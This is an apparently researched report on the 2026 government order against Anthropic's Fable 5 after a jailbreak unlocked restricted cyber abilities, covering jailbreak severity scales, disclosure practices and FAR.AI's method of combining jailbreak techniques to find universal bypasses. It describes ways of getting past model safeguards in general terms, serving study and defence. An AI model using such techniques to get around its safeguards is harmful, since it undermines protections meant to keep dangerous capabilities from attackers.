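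Suppose the jailbroken model finds an easy flaw 98% of the time and the best freely available rival finds it 97% of the time. The capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, is one percentage point. For a difficult flaw, the figures might be 60% and 5%, a gain of 55 points. A test that uses only easy flaws would show almost no gain, whether or not the jailbreak also works on difficult ones.

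### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls, according to Sacks, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

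Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that if Mythos is a cyberweapon, it is hard to deny that a bypass that lets people operate it is serious. Anthropic's statements made this difficult to answer. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* observed that the company had spent months warning that Mythos-class models were dangerous and now had to argue that existing models had similar abilities.

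Officials also had a reply to the point about weaker models. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 can repair the same code, because someone who defeats Fable 5's safeguards gets Mythos, a more capable model.

The case for the order is stronger because officials could not know within a day how far the jailbreak went. They had heard about it from a company with a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success, and a pause, unlike a cyberattack on a bank or a power grid, could be reversed later. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

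Some officials blamed the release itself. A presidential order of 2 June called for voluntary government testing of advanced models before launch, and officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic had failed to "honor" it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* explains that the company had not waited for the government to set up the body that could have approved the release. One official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

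Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. A source close to the company said only that it had notified the government several times and heard no objection. Either way, there was not yet a process for Anthropic to follow. Mowshowitz points out that it was not due to begin until 31 July, so waiting for it would have delayed the release by at least seven weeks. Every developer that releases a frontier model also knows that someone may jailbreak it.

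The government may also have had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. An official told Axios on the day of the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing the model. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the order rested partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecoms firm at the government's request some weeks earlier.

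Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export order.

### How Anthropic and the security experts answered

Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with its reasoning. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that withdrawing models on such grounds "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. UK AISI's 2025 results support this prediction, since its testers jailbroke every system they tried. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

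A source close to the company also disputed the central claim in Sacks's account and told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told the same reporters that the company initially took the position that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. Both may be partly right, since Anthropic could have been willing to improve the classifier over the following days while refusing to take the model offline that afternoon.

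Anthropic had given Fable 5 a wide safety margin, and it argued that the Amazon technique had only unlocked a piece of routine defensive work within that margin. It accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but called the bypass minor.

Moussouris did not think it was a bypass. Defenders need a model that will repair a bug, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm the repair works. She thought Fable 5 was right to repair the code and that, if it made a mistake, it was in refusing the first request. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. Attackers would lose little, because other models, including foreign ones that US export controls cannot reach, would do the same work.

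More than 100 security experts and executives made a similar case in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter, and Moussouris signed it. The letter said Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", as Kahn quotes it, and named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi as alternatives. It warned that the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were catching up quickly. It also said Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security specialists had joked about them on launch day.

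The letter is good evidence of what defenders need, because the signatories know this well. It is much weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. The letter also goes further than Anthropic does by claiming that Mythos-class models are not unusual. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and restricts access for that reason. If the letter is right, Anthropic had less reason to keep Mythos 5 from the public.

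### Whether a jailbreak must give the attacker something new

Much of the argument about Fable 5 came from a disagreement over what counts as a failure. Sacks considered it a failure that someone had bypassed a safeguard on a dangerous ability. Anthropic thought a bypass mattered only if it gave an attacker something that other tools did not. Both sides could accept every fact in the Amazon report and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. The tests on weaker models are crucial under Anthropic's standard but almost irrelevant under Sacks's.

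Mowshowitz sympathises with Anthropic on this, but he gives the other side a good analogy. If a bear escapes from its cage and eats two flowers, the keeper should worry that it escaped, however little it ate. Similarly, a classifier that gets a harmless request wrong may also get a harmful one wrong. Harmless demonstrations also tend to understate what a jailbreak can do, because a responsible researcher will test it on old or artificial flaws to avoid creating a new attack.

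But a rule against any bypass would penalise caution. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak because their developers had not blocked such requests. Fable 5 failed only because Anthropic had tried to block them. Each additional harmless request that a developer blocks as a precaution gives testers another opportunity to find a bypass. Under Sacks's standard, Anthropic could have avoided the problem by letting Fable 5 review code for security flaws from the start.

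Measuring the capability gain avoids this perverse result, but it takes longer, and the size of the gain depends on what the jailbroken model is compared with, which may be the developer's choice. A jailbreak that would have been alarming in June may look minor by December if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

Mowshowitz suggested an experiment to settle the factual question. Testers who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some would use Fable 5 with the Amazon technique, and others would use the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the jailbreak had given them no advantage. If it did much better, Sacks's concern was justified, even though the original demonstration was harmless. This design avoids the main weakness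 of Anthropic's comparison by using a task the weaker models are known to fail. However, it tests only one technique, so a reassuring result would not rule out other jailbreaks.

An emergency pause needs less evidence than a lasting ban. Mowshowitz thought the government's reasons were nonsense, but he argued that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and made its case afterwards, because a future request might be justified. Fable 5 stayed under export controls for 18 days. His rule is reasonable for the first few days, but it becomes harder to defend once the developer and the government have had time to examine the jailbreak.

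### Two weeks of talks

Amodei spent the weekend of 13 June on the phone trying to get the order reversed, and by Sunday senior Anthropic engineers had arrived in Washington. Officials told Axios that Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini would meet the Commerce Department on Monday, and that further meetings were planned at the CIA and with the White House science adviser. The controls were still in place after Monday's talks. Three people briefed on the talks told WIRED that officials still believed some of the guardrails could be disabled, according to an excerpt in the University of Georgia's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*.

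The government's demands were unclear. According to AInauten's summary, *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, WIRED reported that the administration intended to keep Fable 5 offline unless Anthropic could show that nobody could bypass its guardrails. Herrera and Nolan also mention press accounts of such a demand. According to the same AInauten summary, the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some safeguards, and officials were worried about chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. If so, they had evidence beyond the Amazon report.

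This went much further than Sacks's 13 June request for a fix to one jailbreak. Anthropic could block a particular technique, but it could not prove that no technique would ever work, because testers can only report on the attacks they have tried. A person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that the matter might come down to Anthropic's attitude and whether "everyone feels safe, secure and happy"; a developer cannot design a safeguard to meet that standard.

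By 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore both models and include a joint method for judging when a jailbreak was dangerous.

### Mythos 5 returns first

On 26 June, Lutnick let a limited group use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The group comprised more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted to other users and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the controls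 if circumstances changed. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the government trusted the named organisations not to misuse it. Jailbreak resistance matters less when a developer knows who its users are, because a vetted bank has little reason to attack other people's software. It still matters if someone steals a partner's account. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, so its return depended more on its safeguards.

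### The terms on which Fable 5 came back

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove reports that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

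The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Because attackers can retry, it matters how much the model reveals in those cases.

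With the classifier in place, Fable 5 could still find the vulnerabilities, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out, but the system now intercepted the request and passed it to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so a user who tried the Amazon technique in July might have got much the same answer as in June. Judged by what an attacker gains, the fix made very little difference. It did satisfy Sacks's request, because the technique no longer got a user past Fable 5's safeguards.

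Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests from legitimate users during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had said in June that the behaviour could not be fixed without weakening the model for defence. She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block it, but right that blocking it would hinder defenders. She titled a later post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

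Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the government's testers. It will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the new defences. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so readers can't tell from it how much the company conceded to get the order lifted.

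Separately from its agreement with the government, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to monitor reports around the clock. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

Fable 5 could still be jailbroken. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic predicted that people would find many minor jailbreaks and some harmful narrow ones, though it said nobody had yet found a universal one. The government knew this when it let the model return, so if officials had ever required unbreakable guardrails, they had dropped that condition by the end of June.

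### The evidence that stayed out of public view

The public accounts of the Amazon report come from Anthropic, whose product it concerned, and Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose to review it. Their descriptions mostly agree, and Moussouris would have risked a professional reputation by misrepresenting a document that Amazon and the government also had. But readers cannot use these accounts to check how many attempts the researchers made or whether they tried anything more dangerous. Amazon confirmed only that governments often consult it about security risks.

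On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard, when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. He wrote to Anthropic that day of "significant progress", but Axios noted that it was not clear exactly how the company had addressed the jailbreaking concerns.

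The Commerce Department defended the order at a House hearing in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that other government departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

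Kessler's answer makes CAISI's findings especially important. The only CAISI verdict in the announcement of Fable 5's return is Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no test results and does not say when CAISI tested the old safeguards. If CAISI judged them extraordinarily strong before 12 June, the order is hard to explain as a response to weak safeguards. If it reached that view only during the talks, officials may have acted on the Amazon report before learning how limited the jailbreak was.

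## Two proposed scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Officials treated the Amazon finding as a national security threat, while Anthropic called it minor. Within days of the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, as *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 4 July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released another scale. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) describes Anthropic's project as looking at the impact of a jailbreak rather than just whether one is possible. The Forum takes the same approach.

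Ratings are useful because developers can't prevent every jailbreak and have to decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Even if the proof is right, it doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they would allow.

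### The four axes of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic calls its scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Raters score a jailbreak on four axes, two for what an attacker gets from it and two for how quickly it could lead to a real attack.

The first axis is capability gain, which raters measure against existing tools such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. Anthropic reserves the top score of 4 for jailbreaks whose output would have severe consequences if misused and either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify those five.

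Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization measures how little work someone who knows the technique must do to get a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Skill here means skill with language models. Hacking skill falls under capability gain, so a jailbreak that is hard to operate but very useful to an expert hacker would score low on ease of weaponization and high on capability gain.

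The last axis, discoverability, is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

### How the scores become a level

Raters add the four scores to get a provisional level of CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 (5³) times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

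Adding scores makes sense on a scale like this because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

If each extra point meant that a jailbreak was twice as dangerous, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be eight times as dangerous. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should have no severity, however famous or easy to use it is, but adding its 0 for capability gain to three high scores would still give a high total. Anthropic avoids this by ending the scoring as soon as capability gain is 0 and rating the jailbreak CJS-0.

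A jailbreak with a small capability gain can still outscore one with a large gain. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes totals 7. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the rest totals only 4, although it may have revealed a catastrophic flaw. Raters can use their judgement to raise the level in such cases. Anthropic gives three examples of when they might do so: a single output is dangerous enough alone, the developer has no quick fix, or the jailbreak is much worse when combined with others that remain unfixed.

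Raters may not use their judgement to lower the level. This makes it harder for a company to calculate an embarrassing result and then explain it away, though it will leave some jailbreaks with ratings that are too high. But raters also use judgement when they score the axes, and the rule doesn't stop them from choosing a low number there. The score for capability gain matters most because a 0 ends the scoring. Read literally, the draft doesn't let raters raise the level after that.

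### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool or model can. This jailbreak gets a serious rating because it gives an attacker a way into a huge number of systems that nobody yet knows how to defend.

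In a third example, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model's output is the same in both years, but the jailbreak's rating changes because the baseline, what attackers can do without the jailbreak, has risen.

Anthropic also uses a moving baseline to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means both attackers and defenders do the activity. Finding a vulnerability that other widely available models can't easily find is high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it. Finding one that other tools can already find is low-risk, though Anthropic still blocks many such requests as part of its safety margin. As other models improve, requests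 will move from high-risk to low-risk, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 also has four ratings, each from 0 to 3. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) explains that capability gain and capability scope describe severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe likelihood. The baseline for capability gain moves, as it does in Anthropic's draft.

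The Forum gives capability gain extra weight by using it to set both a minimum and a maximum rating. A jailbreak that adds little capability can't get a high rating just because it is broad, easy and well known, and one that adds a great deal can't get a very low rating just because it is narrow. This avoids the problem of the 7-point and 4-point jailbreaks described above. Anthropic's draft instead relies on the rater to notice the problem and raise the level.

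| | Anthropic's CJS draft | The Forum's framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Who is developing it | Anthropic, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google | An industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain; breadth | Capability gain; capability scope |
| How soon it could do harm | Ease of weaponization; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
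| How raters score it | They add four scores to get a level from 0 to 4 | They give four ratings from 0 to 3, grouped into severity and likelihood |
| Special role of capability gain | A score of 0 ends the scoring | It sets a floor and a ceiling |
| Type of misuse | Cyber only | Cyber only |
| Status | Early draft, open to feedback | First version, open to comments until 21 December 2026 |

The Forum advises against relying on its framework before the comment period ends. It plans to refine the framework and, according to Kumari, to test it on different jailbreaks. It would be useful to test whether two teams working separately give the same jailbreak the same rating. If they often disagree about capability gain, a precise formula for the other factors won't help much.

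### Scoring the Fable 5 report twice

The Amazon report on Fable 5 shows how much depends on capability gain. The scores below are an illustration, not an official rating.

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything that the technique got Fable 5 to do. If so, the capability gain is 0 and the rating is CJS-0, regardless of the other three axes. The Forum's ceiling would also keep the rating at the bottom of its scale.

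Now assume that the officials were right and the technique gave users the hacking abilities that made Mythos alarming. Capability gain would be 4. Breadth might be 3, since the technique would work on many kinds of software. Ease of weaponization might be 2, because the researchers needed several manual steps to get usable scripts.

Discoverability is harder to score because the technique fits the descriptions of both the highest and the lowest scores. Amazon's researchers found it in launch week, and Anthropic's executives described it as simple, so it may have been easy enough to find to count as public. But Amazon also reported it confidentially, which earns a 0. If this axis also runs from 0 to 4, the total is from 9 to 13. Anthropic would do better to score how hard a technique is to find separately from who already knows it, because secrecy gives little protection if an attacker can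 quickly find the same technique.

Under the Forum's framework, the officials' assumption would give a capability gain score of 3, the maximum, and the floor would keep the rating high regardless of the other scores.

With a shared scale, the two sides in June would still have disagreed about the capability gain, but they would have known that this was the fact they needed to establish. An experiment like the one Mowshowitz proposed could have tested it. Until then, a single rating would have hidden how little anyone knew. An official with a day to decide would learn more from a range, such as "CJS-0 if weaker models can do the same, CJS-3 or higher if they can't", and an estimate of how long it would take to find out which is right.

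The two scales also favour Anthropic's side in its dispute with David Sacks over what counts as a failure, because under both, a bypass is serious only if the attacker gains something. An official who agreed with Sacks could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still object to a rating of CJS-0.

### How weakly protected rivals lower the rating

Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's rating depends partly on how well other companies protect their models, which varies widely. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so FAR.AI calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model" in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

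Suppose ordinary tools find 10% of the difficult flaws in a set of programs, and models A and B would each find the same 60% if someone jailbroke them. If attackers can jailbreak only A, its jailbreak has a capability gain of 50 percentage points. Once they can jailbreak B as well, neither jailbreak adds anything to what they can get from the other model, so both have a gain of 0, although together they have raised what attackers can find from 10% to 60%. The company behind each model can then cite the other model's jailbreak to claim that its own is harmless.

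This is a defect, but it depends on the rival being both poorly protected and about as capable as A. An easy jailbreak of a model that finds only 20% of the flaws would reduce A's gain from 50 points to 40. If B is the only model that attackers can jailbreak, B's jailbreak keeps its high rating, which correctly marks B as the model to fix first.

One remedy is to limit the baseline to what attackers can get without bypassing anyone's safeguards. A and B would then both have a gain of 50 points. Anthropic's list of existing tools includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which doesn't make clear whether a rival's jailbroken model counts. The company's defence of Fable 5 would still hold under this stricter rule, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the flaws in the Amazon report without a jailbreak. The remedy works less well for open-weight models. Their developers can't take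 back downloaded copies, so it is realistic to include what those copies can do in the baseline.

The case for a moving baseline is that blocking help available elsewhere does little to stop attackers and hinders defenders. Anthropic argues, for example, that if many models can find a vulnerability, it is better for Fable 5 to find and fix it too. A fixed baseline would also become absurd over time, because developers would have to keep treating a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell as an emergency years after every scanner could detect it.

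An older scale treats a jailbreak that affects several companies as more serious. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with a formula given in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested companies whose models the technique works on, and M is the share of tested models it works on. R is the share of forbidden subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and F, or fidelity, is how fully the answers provide the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five companies' models and seven of ten models overall, an attacker can adapt it to two of three subjects, and its answers have a fidelity of 80%. Its score is 6.95. If it worked on only two of the ten models, both from one company, its score would fall to 5.2.

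0DIN's formula is useful for deciding how many developers to warn, while the capability-gain scales are useful for estimating how much one developer's fix would reduce harm. A regulator needs both, because a jailbreak that works on every company's models may look unimportant to each company and still be a serious problem for the public.

### What software security learned from CVSS

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and it gives software makers, their customers and regulators a common way to discuss severity. The comparison supports having a shared scale for jailbreaks, but the history of CVSS also shows how people can misuse one.

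According to Resilient Cyber, many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first. The scores leave out whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, and how important that system is to its owner. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US government has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure that considers more of this context.

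Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based strategies require. For jailbreaks too, evidence of real attacks can be more useful than a careful judgement of how bad an attack would be. The two jailbreak scales consider how easily attackers could find and use a technique, but neither estimates the probability that they will.

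They also give little weight to where a model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. According to Kumari, Microsoft judges an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions rather than by the technique alone. A developer can't know every customer's system, so it may have to rate a jailbreak for a typical attacker and leave customers to adjust the rating. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores either.

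Thousands of customers may each have to install a software patch, so each needs to know which patches are urgent. But when a developer repairs the classifier on a model it runs itself, every user gets the repair at once. A jailbreak rating therefore matters most to a few people at the developer and in government.

Time also affects the two scores differently. Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10, the maximum, because it does as much damage to an unpatched system as it did in 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today is CJS-0 because the attacker doesn't need the model's help. A reader who is used to CVSS could easily mistake the CJS score for a rating of the flaw.

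### Companies that rate their own jailbreaks

Developers wrote both scales and so far do most of the rating. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models are being rated will have the same credibility problem as one that software makers kept for their own products. But the companies know the most about how their safeguards fail, and a published scale lets outsiders check and dispute a rating. Before these drafts, many researchers who reported a jailbreak didn't know how the developer would grade it.

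Resilient Cyber would prefer an outside organisation to maintain the scale, such as the software-security non-profit OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system called AIVSS. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has a stake in this choice. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency. Moving the scale to OWASP would stop one company from controlling it but would not remove the industry's influence.

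Having outsiders rate jailbreaks would matter more than having outsiders write the scale, because a company can apply a fair scale honestly and still get a low rating by choosing an easy task. An outside tester would need the jailbreak to check whether this had happened.

### The dispute over reporting and repair

A rating also does little good if the developer never receives the report or takes months to act on it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave argue that both problems are common. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

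Researchers without such contacts have fewer options. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

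Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of the government's order, rather than because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than biological ones. The timing is consistent with their view, but a company also has a stronger reason to keep a jailbreak secret when publishing it could help someone make a biological weapon.

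Barton-Cooper and Gleave see two reasons a developer might play down a report. A successful jailbreak is bad publicity for a company that advertises how well its models withstand attack. A written record of a known danger could also help someone later sue the company for negligence. These incentives are good reasons not to let the developer's rating be final, though they don't prove that any particular rating was too low.

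Google has said that bounty-style programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports them in many cases, since it can retrain its classifiers within days to weeks. But Anthropic's draft allows for jailbreaks that have no quick fix because they exploit one of the model's basic abilities. A fixed deadline for every repair would therefore be a mistake. Developers would find it easier to meet a deadline that required them either to repair the jailbreak or to explain the delay to an outside body, and they would find it harder to ignore.

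In software security, researchers can press a slow company to fix a flaw by threatening to publish it after an agreed period, usually a few months. Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons advice could endanger the public, so this threat is harder to use responsibly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers warn governments and other developers and, after a repair, describe their findings in general terms. They also want companies to publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert.

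Their longer-term proposal is a clearing house that would receive reports, rate them, notify every affected company and publish how long each takes to fix the problem. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre. With a clearing house, the company with the most to lose from a rating would no longer decide it. The clearing house would need very strong security, because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal.

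AI companies already share some information with each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This can help one member block an attack that another has seen, but it doesn't give researchers or the public a way to find out whether anyone acted on a warning.

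### Why neither scale can serve as a pass mark

A regulator could not yet use either scale to set a maximum rating for release, such as "no model may have a jailbreak above CJS-2". One reason is that both scales cover only cyber misuse, while the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were mainly about biological weapons.

The axes would need changes before anyone could use them for biology. In a cyberattack, ease of weaponization mostly depends on how easily an attacker can get from a prompt to working code. In a biological attack, using the model is a small part of the effort, and most of the rest is laboratory work. 0DIN's scale does cover chemical and biological threats (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*), but it measures how much forbidden content an answer contains, and an answer can contain a great deal without telling an attacker more than a textbook would.

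A more basic difficulty is that each scale rates a single jailbreak, while a release decision concerns a whole model, including the jailbreaks nobody has found. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on one model and find two jailbreaks rated CJS-2, then spend 10 hours on another and find none. The second model has the better record, but perhaps only because it was tested less. A pass mark based on known jailbreaks would reward developers for testing less, unless it also specified how much testing is required, who does it and what access they have.

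It would also have to specify how to treat jailbreaks that have been fixed. Under a rule that counted only unfixed jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol could have passed as soon as OpenAI blocked the ones UK AISI had found, even though UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

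## Independent tests that compare models' safeguards

A pass mark would be fair only if testers examined every company's model in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, so outsiders learn little about how it compares with a competitor's. In July 2026, FAR.AI published its leaderboard, for which it ran the same attacks on models from four companies. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers many more models.

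### How FAR.AI tested the models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) draws on 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers usually rebuilt the idea behind a published prompt so that any request could be inserted, rather than copying the prompt word for word, because companies tend to block published prompts quickly. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen.

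They used these combinations to make 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use, however they were worded. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if fewer than four succeeded. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, then ran those that still worked at least half the time on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

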